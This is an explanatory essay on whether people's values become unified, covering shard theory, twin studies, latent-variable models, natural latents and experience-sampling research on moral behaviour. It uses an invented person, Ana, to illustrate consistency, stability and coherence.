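# Do moral identity, dissonance reduction and reflection unify a person's values over time?

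## What does it mean to say that people's values become unified?

A value is a lasting concern that guides a person's actions, judgments and feelings. Honesty and concern for animals are values, but a craving for lunch is not, because it passes. Most psychologists also define values as general. *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, for instance, defines them as broad goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in a person's life.

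Some theorists hold instead that people first acquire many separate reactions, each triggered by its own kind of situation, and only later, if at all, join them into one set of values. They might do so through their view of themselves as moral, pressure to be consistent, or reflection. Whether they do is hard to test, because a person can talk as if she had one set of values without having one. One reason for doubt is that the general moral values people profess are poor predictors of what they do from day to day, a problem that *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* addresses.

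### Values as reactions to particular situations

Shard theory is a recent and unusually explicit version of the starting picture. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher, published it in 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. They hoped that explaining how humans acquire values would help with that problem. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences on decision-making that reinforcement forms and particular contexts activate. Pope and Turner call each influence a shard. A plainer name is context-bound heuristic, meaning a learned reaction that affects choices only in situations like those where the person learned it.

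Their main example is a small child who likes juice. *Shard Theory*, a later appraisal of whether the idea holds for humans, repeats the example. The child grabs a pouch, drinks and enjoys the taste, which sets off the brain's reward circuitry. The brain then strengthens whatever it was doing just before the reward, a step known as credit assignment. Because the child was looking at a pouch and reaching for it, the link from seeing a pouch to reaching for it grows stronger. If nothing in the room looks like a pouch or brings one to mind, nothing sets the reaching off.

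The reaction can widen as the child gets better at predicting its surroundings. The child learns to move around to find the pouch, and later to work out where a pouch might be. Those steps also come before juice, so reward strengthens them too. The child now pursues juice it cannot see, which looks much like wanting juice in general, but it still has to think of juice first.

Other rewards build other reactions in the same way. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile, the reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Pope and Turner say that two reactions that fire at once are "bidding". Each makes plans like those that once led to its own reward more likely, and the person's actual plan has to resolve the conflict somehow.

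Pope and Turner argued for their theory without running experiments, and it is hard to test because an adult's reactions should depend on their whole history of rewards. They also give no measure of how similar two situations must be before a reaction carries over. Reinforcement may not be the only way people learn values, either. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) proposes that a change in social structure leads to conditioned reinforcement, which pushes people towards new values, while imitation pulls them back towards the old ones. Someone who copies a whole way of life might adopt values that already fit together and so have no need to unify them.

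Ana, an invented example, never lies to her family but pads her expense claims at work. She gives to charity when somebody asks her in person, and she loves animals but eats meat. A shard theorist would find this unremarkable. Perhaps she once lost a parent's trust by lying, and so learned to be honest with her family. When she padded an expense claim, she didn't see anyone she was deceiving, and she got a little more money each time. Charity collectors at the door thank her, which a letter asking for a donation can't do. She learned tenderness from being around living animals and a taste for meat at the dinner table, where no living animal was in view. She learned each reaction separately, and nothing in the learning described so far has led her to compare them.

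### The objection from behaviour genetics

Critics of shard theory argue that it gives genes too small a role. Pope and Turner hold that genes supply fairly crude reward circuitry and that the brain learns most of the rest from scratch. Behaviour geneticists, who study how much of the variation in people's traits is due to genetic differences, have found genetic influence on almost every trait they have examined. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* traces how the conclusion that all traits are heritable became known as the field's first law.

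Much of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary among people. The standard model, which *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lays out, divides the variation in a trait into additive genetic effects (A), environment that the twins share (C) and environment that they do not share (E). Taken as fractions, the three add up to 1. Let r be the correlation between twins, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Then:

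r for identical twins = A + C

r for fraternal twins = A/2 + C

Subtracting the lower line from the upper cancels C and leaves half of A, so A is twice the difference between the two correlations. In this simple model, A is the heritability. If identical twins correlated at 0.50 on a questionnaire about respect for tradition and fraternal twins at 0.30, A would be 0.40, C would be 0.10, and E would be the remaining 0.50.

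*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed every published twin study of values. For most values and in most studies, identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, though leaving out the non-significant estimates may well overstate heritability. The home that twins share generally mattered less, while the environment they do not share contributed to every value. Results for personality are similar: *Heritability of personality* (2015), a meta-analysis of data on more than 100,000 people, put average heritability at 40%. *Missing compared to what?* reports that a large meta-analysis of twin studies, covering almost 18,000 traits of all kinds, estimated heritability at 49% and the contribution of the shared environment at 17%.

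These percentages depend heavily on the method used. The figure for personality was 47% in twin studies but only 22% in family and adoption studies. The twin model assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins, and its E term also includes measurement error. A heritability of 40% means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in a trait within a particular population, not that genes made 40% of Ana's honesty.

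Pope and Turner answered that they had never meant to deny any of this, and that a heritability of around one half for values would not surprise them. Their claim was about mechanism. Genes cannot easily specify a learned concept such as death, because the concept has no predictable place in the brain. Genes can, however, make one person's reward circuitry differ from another's, and that circuitry shapes what the person learns throughout life. If Ana's genes make a stranger's thanks unusually pleasant to her, she will pick up generosity faster than her neighbour does, and researchers running a twin study will correctly find that generosity is heritable. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the theory compatible with nearly any heritability figure short of the extremes, so twin studies cannot do much to confirm it.

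Whether a person's values become unified is a separate question from where those values come from. Heritability concerns differences between people, usually on one trait at a time, while unification concerns how values are connected within one person. Ana's honesty at home and her honesty at work could both be strongly heritable yet unconnected. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, a twin study, reports a similar result. The researchers suspected that justice sensitivity, the readiness to react to unfairness, covered two motives, one principled and one opportunistic, and they found separate heritable motivations behind it.

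Behaviour genetics offers a rival explanation, though. Ana's genes will be the same at sixty as at thirty, so if her values are much the same too, part of the reason may be genetic, and she may not have consolidated them at all.

### Three proposed routes

The consolidation claim is that people do more than accumulate reactions: they join them. Theorists have proposed three routes.

The moral self-concept is meant to carry over from one setting to another. Once Ana has come to think of herself as an honest person through her family life, she applies that description elsewhere, so padding an expense claim threatens her idea of who she is. Consistency pressure is meant to work through the discomfort Ana feels when she notices that her beliefs, attitudes and actions conflict, which she can relieve by changing one of them. When Ana reflects, she is meant to compare two cases that she judges differently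 and, if she finds no relevant difference, revise a judgment or a principle.

On each route, people can easily rationalize their behavior instead of changing it. Ana can go on thinking of herself as honest by deciding that everybody pads expenses and the company expects it. She can relieve her discomfort with an excuse. Asked for a relevant difference between a dog and a pig, she can make one up. In each case, her account of herself becomes more consistent but her behavior stays the same. Much of the dispute over consolidation is about how often this happens.

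Some theorists argue that people eventually combine their values into a single goal, but consolidation does not require this. Ana could care about her family, animals and fairness separately and still have values that fit together.

### Consistency, stability and coherence

"Unified" can mean three things, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Consistency is sameness across situations, as when Ana is as honest with her employer as with her sister. Stability is sameness over time, as when Ana still cares in ten years about what she cares about now. Coherence is fit among a person's judgments and principles, as when Ana's view of eating pork agrees with her beliefs about how to treat animals.

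Ana could be perfectly stable without having either of the others. For thirty years she might pad her claims every month, never lie at home, and eat meat while remaining just as fond of animals. A researcher who measured her values twice in that time would get the same results.

She could also be consistent across situations while contradicting her principles and changing over time. Suppose she believes that killing animals for pleasure is wrong, but eats meat for pleasure wherever she eats. Her conduct is the same in every situation, and it always contradicts her principle. If she gives up meat next year and takes it up again the year after, she is still consistent across situations within each year, but her conduct is not stable over time.

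An example of coherence without the others is a little harder to construct. Ana might conclude that deceit is wrong only towards people who trust her personally, and that an accounts department does not trust her in that way. Her judgments about her family and her expenses now agree with a principle, but she still lies on her expenses and tells her family the truth. A year later, a book might persuade her to adopt an equally tidy principle that leads to different verdicts.

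Unification would therefore change different things in Ana depending on which sense is meant. If she became consistent, her conduct at work and at home would match, and she would give as readily when the charity writes as when its collector calls. Consistency could change her for better or worse, since she could also achieve it by starting to lie to her family. If she became stable, nobody would notice a difference this week, but a new job or circle of friends would no longer shift what she cares about. If she became coherent, she would have to resolve the conflict between eating meat and loving animals. She might give up meat, decide that her love of animals never extended to pigs, or find a difference between pigs and dogs that stands up to questioning.

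Whether Ana counts as inconsistent depends on which value the observer credits her with. She is honest in one setting and dishonest in another, but she may have been loyal to her family throughout, and the expense claims might even pay for her children's shoes. An observer who chooses the value after seeing the behaviour can make almost anyone look consistent, so researchers need to test whether a real variable lies behind the behaviour. Values may also be unstable. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* cites earlier work in which people's moral values fluctuated more over time than their political identities did.

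### How to read the size of an effect

Psychologists report most of the relevant evidence as effect sizes, numbers that measure how strong a relationship is or how large a difference is. One of these is the correlation r, which came up earlier with the twins. An r of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, at least along a straight line, and an r of 1 means that it predicts the other exactly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other. Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues note in *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction* that the personalities of parents and their children usually correlate at 0.15 or less, though they believe typical studies bias this figure. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation. If a parent is more outgoing than most people, it raises the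 chance that the child is too from 50% to about 55%.

Researchers usually measure the difference between two groups with d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, surveyed 835 Americans and 1,659 Britons and found that older adults scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than young ones on a group of moral concerns that includes loyalty, authority and purity. If scores are bell-shaped and equally spread in both groups, a d of 0.75 means that about 77% of the older group scored above the younger group's average. A d of 0.2 would put that figure at 58%. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The measure g is d corrected for small samples, and the two differ by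 less than 2% once a study has fifty participants.

Both r and d describe groups. Suppose an experimenter reminded a thousand people like Ana of their honesty, and the amount they padded their claims fell by a d of 0.2. Everyone might have padded a little less, or a few might have stopped while the rest padded as much as before. The experimenter could not tell which from d alone.

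## How could we tell a real stable value from a story about one?

Suppose Ana says that honesty is one of her values, and her friends agree. They have seen her hand in a lost wallet and own up to breaking a vase, and they infer that something in her explains both acts. Psychologists call such a thing a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but people infer because it would explain why several things they do observe go together. Intelligence and extraversion are also latent variables. But people can infer a latent variable that doesn't exist, and Ana can make this mistake about herself as easily as a psychologist can.

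### Common causes and summaries

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman modelled scores on different mental tests as effects of one general ability. If that ability is the only reason the scores go together, then among people with the same amount of it, those who do well on one test should be no more likely than the others to do well on the next. Psychologists call this local independence. Looking for a latent variable means looking for something that makes the correlations disappear once you hold it fixed.

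A variable can be a common cause of the observations or a summary of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the first with dominance. Dominant people are more inclined to agree that they would make good military leaders and that they try to control others, so dominance, if it exists, causes the answers. Socioeconomic status is a summary that researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises a person's status, but a rise in status doesn't cause the pay rise.

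Ana's honesty could be a common cause of her honest acts or a summary of them. If it is a common cause, something in her makes her hand in lost wallets and tell her sister the truth, and if it weakened, she would do both less often. If it is a summary, it is like a record her friends have kept of how she acts. The record might be accurate, and useful to a landlord, but a change in one kind of honest act would not change the others.

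Some statisticians have thought that latent variables only summarize observed ones. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that latent variables can never contain more than the observed variables do, and that "verbal ability" is shorthand for some correlations between tests. Borsboom and colleagues object that on this view every test has its own latent variable, so it would make no sense to ask whether a questionnaire about honesty at home and one about honesty at work measure the same thing. Nor could anyone be mistaken about how honest Ana is, because her score would be her honesty. The same three psychologists concluded in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

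They don't claim that a good statistical fit shows that the attribute exists. They cite a 1978 demonstration by Wood, who had people toss coins and treated the tosses as answers to test questions. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, even though nobody has an ability to toss heads. In that model, a person's chance of a right answer depends only on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. It is just as hard to tell from the data what form a variable takes, because the correlations that psychologists explain with five dimensions of personality would fit six types of person equally well.

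Godfrey Thomson's explanation for correlated test scores, a rival to Spearman's, bears directly on shard theory. According to *A Gaggle of g's*, an account of their dispute, Thomson accepted factor analysis (the method of describing many correlations with a few latent variables) as a description, and doubted only the causal claims that people might base on it. He imagined many small "bonds" in the mind, whose nature he left open. Each test draws on some of the bonds, and two tests correlate to the extent that they draw on the same ones. The same could be true of honest acts. Suppose that people differ independently in the strength of 100 small reactions, and that each act draws on a random 20 of them. Two acts will share four of their 20 reactions on average, and so will correlate at about 0.2. A factor analysis would find one main factor, even though no one has a single underlying trait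 of honesty.

Finally, most of these models describe differences between people. Researchers give many people a set of questions once and find that a latent variable accounts for who scores higher than whom. In such a model Ana's own level is a constant, so it can't correlate with anything she does. Borsboom and colleagues report simulations in which each simulated person had a different structure, with one latent variable for some and two or more for others. A model with only one or two latent variables still fitted the population excellently. So a study could find a single honesty factor across a thousand people even if honesty isn't a single variable within most of them.

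Whether such a variable is a cause at all is disputed. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, credited him with making explicit how strong the assumptions behind these models are. The consolidation claim requires a variable that acts within individuals anyway, since it is about something that happens inside Ana. Testing it properly means following the same people through many situations.

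### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study when different minds are bound to arrive at the same concepts, offer a stricter definition of a latent variable worth believing in. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, require two things of it. Write the observed parts as X₁, …, Xₙ and the latent variable as Λ. The first requirement is mediation:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

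In words, the parts are independent given the latent. Once you know Λ, learning one part tells you nothing more about the others, which is local independence again. The other requirement is redundancy, and its older form, from the two researchers' blog post *Natural Latents: The Math*, is:

P(Λ | X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(Λ | all the parts except Xᵢ), for every i

Someone missing any one part can recover the latent as well as someone who has them all. The condition in the 2025 paper is stronger, because each part alone must determine the latent, so that Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for some function fᵢ. For real cases, which meet this only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell require that H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, where H is how many bits of uncertainty about Λ remain after seeing the part, and ε is a small number.

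Temperature is their standard example. Take two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn practically nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other. The bias of a die is a little harder. A thousand rolls are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of it as all 1,000, but a single roll gives a very poor one. So we treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other. Human acts are similar, because a single act is poor evidence of a person's values, so we have to group many together.

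A natural latent must contain everything the parts share, since it makes them independent, and nothing else, since it can be recovered from each part. Any two natural latents over the same parts must therefore carry the same information. (A later post, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, gives a shorter, algebraic proof of the theorem behind this.) If Ana's honesty is a natural latent across her family life and her working life, then two observers with very different theories of human nature who each find a natural latent in her conduct will have found the same variable, a guarantee that doesn't hold for stories about her.

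The average of ten rolls doesn't qualify, because the rolls are not independent given the average. If you know the average and nine of the rolls, you can calculate the tenth exactly. A slightly uncertain estimate of the bias doesn't have this problem.

A natural latent need not be a single mechanism. Temperature, for example, reflects the motion of enormous numbers of molecules. If every act of Ana's drew at random on the same 100 small reactions, their total strength would be very nearly a natural latent between one large batch of acts and another, and we could fairly call that total her honesty. The total would stop being a natural latent if some reactions worked only at home and others only at the office. Unification therefore depends on whether her acts in different situations draw on the same reactions.

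### Why a stable average proves little

Suppose each person has a steady level of honesty, and these levels have a variance of 1 across people. Each act's honesty score is the person's level plus noise with a variance of 4, which represents mood, hurry, temptation and anything else that differs between occasions. The 4 is an assumption, and only field data on moral behaviour can supply the real figure. Scores for single acts then have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so two acts by the same person correlate at 1/5, or 0.2, which looks like poor evidence for a stable value.

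The noise in an average of 10 acts has a variance of 4/10 = 0.4, so two such averages correlate at 1/1.4, or 0.71. Observing more acts also reduces an observer's uncertainty about one person's level. If the level and the noise follow bell curves, the variance left after n acts is 4/(4 + n), which is 0.8 after one act, 0.29 after 10 and 0.004 after 1,000. One act, like one roll of a die, gives little information, but two batches of 500 acts would each reduce the variance to 0.008. In this imaginary population, the level meets both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions to a good approximation.

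Now suppose each person has two independent values, one governing acts at home and one governing acts at work, each again with a variance of 1. A psychologist who doesn't know this averages five home acts and five work acts for each person. The average of the two values has a variance of 0.5, and the noise still adds 0.4, so if she repeats this with ten new acts, the two averages correlate at 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. With 50 acts of each kind, the noise falls to 0.04 and the correlation rises to 0.5/0.54, or 0.93. She would probably report a highly stable trait of honesty, but she would have measured the average of two separate values, which is stable because each of them is.

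The table also includes an intermediate case where half the variance of each level comes from something common to home and work and half is local.

| What home and work share | Retest of the overall average, 10 acts | Retest of the overall average, 100 acts | Home average against work average, 5 acts each | Home average against work average, 50 acts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
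| Half | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Everything | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

With 100 acts, the retest correlation barely changes (0.93, 0.95, 0.96) as the true structure goes from two unrelated values to a single one, while the correlation between home and work rises from 0 to 0.93. Stable averages therefore do not prove that a person has one value. Gathering more acts makes the retest correlation less informative, because almost any mixture of steady things looks steady when averaged over enough acts.

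### Five tests

Better evidence has to come from tests where one value and a set of local reactions would lead to different results. Here, a person with only a story has local reactions of the kind shard theory describes, plus an account of herself that joins them together. If she consults that account before she acts and it changes what she does, she should start to pass the tests. This is roughly how the moral self-concept route is supposed to work.

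A real value should predict what a person does in a new situation. Suppose Ana takes a second job at a shop, where she handles cash for the first time. If she has a single value of honesty, her record elsewhere should predict what she does at the till. Researchers would need to observe many acts there, because most of the variation in single acts is noise. In the example above, even an average over 100 earlier acts correlates only 0.44 with one new act. If Ana has only a story, her record will predict her conduct only as far as the shop resembles a place where she has already learned a reaction. Her own explanation will fit whatever she does, since she can describe honesty as her usual self and dishonesty as a special case.

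A person who fails this test may still hold the value. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, points out that a choice depends on how a person divides up the options. Asking "meat or dairy?" leads to a different dinner from asking "spicy or non-spicy?". Similarly, Ana might care about honesty everywhere but never think of an expense claim as a question of honesty.

The mediation condition gives us a test. If one value explains why Ana's acts go together, then once you know her overall level, knowing one of her acts at home should not help you predict another. If she instead has two unrelated values, one for home and one for work, it still helps. In the example above, if you knew the average of each person's home and work levels exactly, two home acts would still correlate at 0.11. A home act and a work act would correlate at −0.11, because among people with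 the same overall level, those who are more honest at home must be less honest at work. These correlations are small, but between averages of 25 acts they would be 0.76 and −0.76. In practice, some leftover correlation is likely even for people who do have a general value, since acts in one place share a boss, a temptation or a habit. The size of the leftover is therefore more informative than its existence.

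A real stable value should be recoverable from any subset of contexts. A researcher who watches people only at work and among strangers should rank them by honesty in much the same order as one who watches them only at home and among friends. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) applied the same logic to intelligence in *Just one g*. They reasoned that if general intelligence predicts a range of performances, the general factor from one set of mental tests should be closely related to the factor from a dissimilar set. They reported consistent results from three sets of tests.

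A test for a stable value should compare separate sets of contexts, because leaving out one context at a time can make unrelated values look like a single one. Suppose ten unrelated values govern ten contexts. The average over all ten contexts correlates at 0.95 with the average over any nine, because they have nine contexts in common. Averages over two separate sets of five contexts correlate at 0. This is a good practical reason to prefer the stronger form of redundancy, in which each part must be enough by itself, and Wentworth and Lorell have largely moved to that form too. If people have only stories, their ranking will depend on which contexts the researcher sampled. Self-reports can't settle this test, because people carry the same description of themselves around and might well repeat it in every context.

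*Spread of a change from one context to others.* Correlations leave open which way the causes run, and an experiment can help. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, show that a single latent cause puts a strict limit on what an experiment may find. If a treatment works only by changing the latent variable, it must change every indicator in proportion to how strongly that indicator responds to the variable:

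change in Xᵢ / λᵢ = change in Xⱼ / λⱼ

Here λ is the strength of the response. Suppose honesty at work responds half as strongly as honesty at home. An exercise that raises the home score by 0.4 should raise the work score by 0.2. If it changes only one score, the single-cause reading is false, even if a one-factor model fitted the original correlations well. The single-cause reading also implies that the same equation holds between the indicators and later outcomes. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to a well-known life-satisfaction questionnaire and later deaths, and found strong evidence against a single underlying variable explaining the link.

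If Ana has only a story about a stable value, an exercise that makes her more truthful with her family won't change her expense claims, though it may change how she talks about both. The exercise has to be one that could plausibly act on the value itself. An audit would probably make her expense claims more accurate without making her more truthful at home, but that wouldn't show that she lacks a general value, because an audit works through fear of the auditors. A change that did spread wouldn't prove a common cause either. If beliefs hold each other in place, as in network models, a change in one could pass along a chain to the others.

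One test is whether a person acts on the value when nobody is watching. If she has only a story, told mostly for other people, she should behave worse when they can't find out, whereas someone with the value should behave about the same. Researchers could, for instance, let Ana roll a die in private many times and pay her by the numbers she reports. No single report could show that she lied, but 30 sixes in a row would. Ana may also be telling the story to herself, though, and so avoid lies too large to excuse. Whether she tells small, easily excused lies is therefore better evidence here than whether she tells big ones.

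This test would unfairly reject some values. If Ana values her family's trust, a lie that nobody could ever discover may not conflict with that value. But the private die can distinguish honesty from fear of being caught, which the other four tests could mistake for it. Someone who is merely afraid of being caught might tell the truth at home, at work and at a new till, and become more truthful in all three if she grew more afraid, because her fear would be a real common cause of her honest acts.

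## How much does a person's moral behaviour vary from one occasion to the next?

To test for a real value, researchers have to watch the same people in many situations. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May did this with schoolchildren in the 1920s, recording when they were honest and when they deceived. The philosopher John Doris reports in *Character and Consistency* (2002) that children were honest in one situation and dishonest in another, even when the two were quite similar. Hartshorne and May concluded in 1928 that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

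In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed their work along with several other studies. According to William Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), Mischel consistently found that behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4. If scores follow bell curves, a child who is more honest than most in one situation has about a 60% chance of being more honest than most in the next when the correlation is 0.3, and about a 63% chance when it is 0.4.

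### The case against general character traits

Doris used findings like these to argue against a view he calls globalism, which he thinks is widespread in both moral philosophy and personality psychology. A globalist believes that traits are stable and consistent, even across very different situations, and that a person with one good trait is more likely to have others (evaluative integration). If globalism is true and Ana is honest, she is probably also kinder and braver than most people.

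Doris accepts the claim that traits are stable but rejects the other claims. He thinks people have "local" traits, which can be very narrow. Someone might always help in one kind of situation and always refuse in another that looks almost the same. Shard theory predicts something similar, though Pope and Turner based it on a theory of learning, while Doris based his view on records of behaviour.

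Doris asks only that someone with a trait act on it with a probability markedly above chance, and he admits that "markedly" is vague. Critics who accuse people like him of demanding that an honest person be honest every time are wrong about him. He also asks that some of the situations be diagnostic, meaning hard enough that many people would fail to act well in them. If Ana tells the truth when she has no reason to lie, we learn little about her honesty.

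*Virtues, vices, and situations* replies to this position by defending ordinary talk about character. It treats having a trait as a matter of degree and argues that such talk serves a purpose in moral life that local traits can't. That may be so, but people could lack general traits even if we need them for praise and trust. A better reply draws on a textbook summary from W. W. Norton, which points out that a correlation of 0.40 is more impressive than people often recognize, and that many important effects of situations on behaviour are no larger than the effects of personality traits.

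### Traits as distributions of moments

Fleeson thinks both sides were right, because they were talking about different things. In his experience-sampling studies, people carried small electronic devices for a few weeks and rated several times a day, from 1 to 7, how well each of five broad traits described what they were doing. The ratings give each person a distribution for each trait, showing how often she acted at each level.

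A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than average behaviour varied from person to person, and about as much as that person's emotions did. But each person's average hardly changed. Average behaviour in one week correlated with average behaviour in another at about 0.9, which is among the highest correlations in psychology.

Fleeson and Gallagher (2009), in *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation*, combined fifteen experience-sampling studies to test whether the traits people report on a questionnaire show up in their behaviour when the pressures and consequences are real. According to a summary by Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022) in *How Stable, Really?*, a person's standing on a trait generally predicted the overall level of the matching behaviour, but behaviour varied more within people than between them. Fleeson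 and Gallagher wrote that "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states", where a state is how someone acts or feels at one moment. Gori and colleagues followed two students for a week, prompting them about twice an hour. Both students' ratings of their own personality fluctuated slightly more than their ratings of their moods.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole trait theory*, turned this picture into a theory in which a trait has two parts. The descriptive part is the whole distribution of a person's states. The explanatory part is the set of mechanisms that produce those states, such as her goals, her beliefs and how she interprets her situation. Suppose Ana's honesty on a scale of 1 to 7 is usually a 6 but sometimes a 2. At dinner she wants to keep her sister's trust and believes a lie would damage it. When she fills in an expense form, she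 wants to be finished and believes that everybody rounds up. These changes in her goals and beliefs explain the spread of her honesty, and the goals and beliefs she has most often explain where its centre lies.

Whole trait theory is called "whole" because it combines a description of behaviour with an explanation of it. The mechanisms in that explanation need not be connected to each other. Ana's distribution would look the same whether it came from a single concern for honesty that sometimes lost to other goals or from a dozen unrelated habits. The theory is therefore compatible with shard theory, and it isn't enough on its own to determine whether her values are unified.

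Any argument about real values needs a measure of how much behaviour varies between occasions compared with between people, and experience sampling supplies one. In the imaginary population whose single acts correlated at 0.2, occasions added four times as much variation as people did. Real ratings of everyday behaviour are steadier. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) found that 48% to 58% of the variation in momentary ratings of the five broad traits lay between people, so occasions and people mattered about equally. For older adults, *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) reports 31% to 55% for behaviours, and correlations above 0.9 between one week's average trait-related experiences and the next week's.

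### Steady people or steady lives?

Doris argues that people's circumstances are fairly structured, so their average behaviour can be steady without any general trait behind it. A nurse, for example, performs many kind acts each week because the ward requires them, and she would look reliably kind even if nothing about her were unusual.

Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, tested whether people are consistent only because each one keeps returning to the same situations. They brought 97 people into a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions, where the researchers controlled the situations and 183 observers rated how the participants behaved. If people's choice of situations explained their consistency, most of it should have disappeared. Instead, the features of each person's distribution of behaviour were still highly consistent, with correlations of about 0.80,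 and Fleeson and Law concluded that the consistency came from the people themselves. The observers' ratings also confirmed that most of the variation in behaviour was within people, so that finding wasn't just an effect of how people describe themselves.

These figures are compatible with Mischel's, because averages over ten sessions can correlate at 0.80 even if single sessions correlate at only 0.29. They also don't refute Doris, who never denied that people are stable. A laboratory is one kind of place, and someone who behaves the same way in every session there might behave quite differently with her children. But Fleeson and Law did weaken the idea that people are steady only because their surroundings are.

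The 2026 field data also support this. When people rated the situations they were in, only 11% to 25% of the variation lay between people. Most of it came from each person moving through different situations, so people differed less in the situations they encountered than in their behaviour. The share between people was highest for deception, which some people regularly saw more of around them than others did. But these are ratings of how situations seemed, and a suspicious person may see deception where others don't.

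### Moral behaviour in daily life

Most of this research concerns traits such as extraversion, and moral behaviour might be different. In *A foundation beam for studying morality from a personological point of view*, Meindl, Jayawickreme and colleagues (2015) developed a new way to measure moral behaviour and used it in two experience-sampling studies with 4,075 observations in total. They reported that moral behaviour is consistent in many ways.

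People's reports of their own moral behaviour are weak evidence here, though. People tend to view themselves favourably, especially on qualities that others praise or blame. And if Ana thinks of herself as honest, she may repeat that description each time she gets a phone prompt about how honest she has just been.

Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, avoided the problem by listening to people instead of asking them. For one or two weekends, 186 people wore a small recorder that switched itself on for 30 to 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes. Research assistants coded 19,063 clips for seven good behaviours (such as thanking, apologizing and offering help) and seven bad ones (such as blaming, bragging and criticizing). Participants knew that researchers would code their behaviour, but nobody mentioned morality to them.

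People differed a great deal. On average they expressed gratitude in 3.2% of their conversations, but one woman did so in 17.5% and 16 people never did. The average rate of criticizing others was 4.6%, and the highest was 22.2%.

Two of the samples wore the recorder on two weekends, so Bollich and colleagues could check whether people kept their places relative to one another. Among 73 adults in a meditation trial, the correlation between weekends about ten weeks apart averaged 0.52. Among 11 women with rheumatoid arthritis it averaged 0.47 over four weeks, but with so few people that figure is compatible with anything from about −0.18 to 0.84, so the evidence comes mainly from the larger sample.

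Its average hides a wide range:

| Behaviour (73 adults, weekends about ten weeks apart) | Correlation between weekends | Agreement among coders |
|---|---|---|
| Apologizing | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Offering help | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Complaining | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Showing affection | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Showing sympathy | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Praising | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Showing gratitude | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Bragging | 0.01 | 0.53 |

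The correlation between weekends for help looks suspiciously high. Coders agreed poorly about what counted as help, and if their errors had been independent from one weekend to the next, the correlation could hardly have been above 0.27. But the same assistants coded a given participant on both weekends, so an assistant who counted help generously would have made that participant look reliably helpful. The same may be true of sympathy. Leaving help out lowers the average correlation only to about 0.49, so this doesn't undo the finding, but some of the strongest evidence of stability looks weaker.

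As a benchmark, the team also measured the use of words with no moral content, such as articles, prepositions and numbers. This was about as stable as moral behaviour, averaging 0.45 over the same ten weeks. Bollich and colleagues find the stability of moral behaviour impressive, since they expected word use to be very steady. But the result could also mean that how often someone apologizes, for example, is just another steady habit of speech.

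A single clip was a poor guide to how a person usually behaved. Each participant in the larger sample had roughly 68 usable clips per weekend. For averages of 68 clips to correlate at 0.52, two single clips from the same person need to correlate at only about 0.016, assuming that people didn't change in between. That implies that the variance among one person's clips was about 60 times the variance between people, whereas the two are about equal for ratings of broad traits. The ratio is so high mostly because a clip lasts under a minute and people have no reason to apologize in most minutes.

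Some people who never apologized in the recordings may have had no occasion to. In *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a diary study designed to test whole trait theory on positive qualities of character, Wagner and Gander distinguish strengths that are fairly constant from those that appear only when something calls for them, and ask whether the second kind vary more from day to day. Bravery presumably belongs to the second kind. A firefighter is no less brave on holiday, but a researcher who averaged her brave behaviour over that week would be measuring her opportunities as well as her character.

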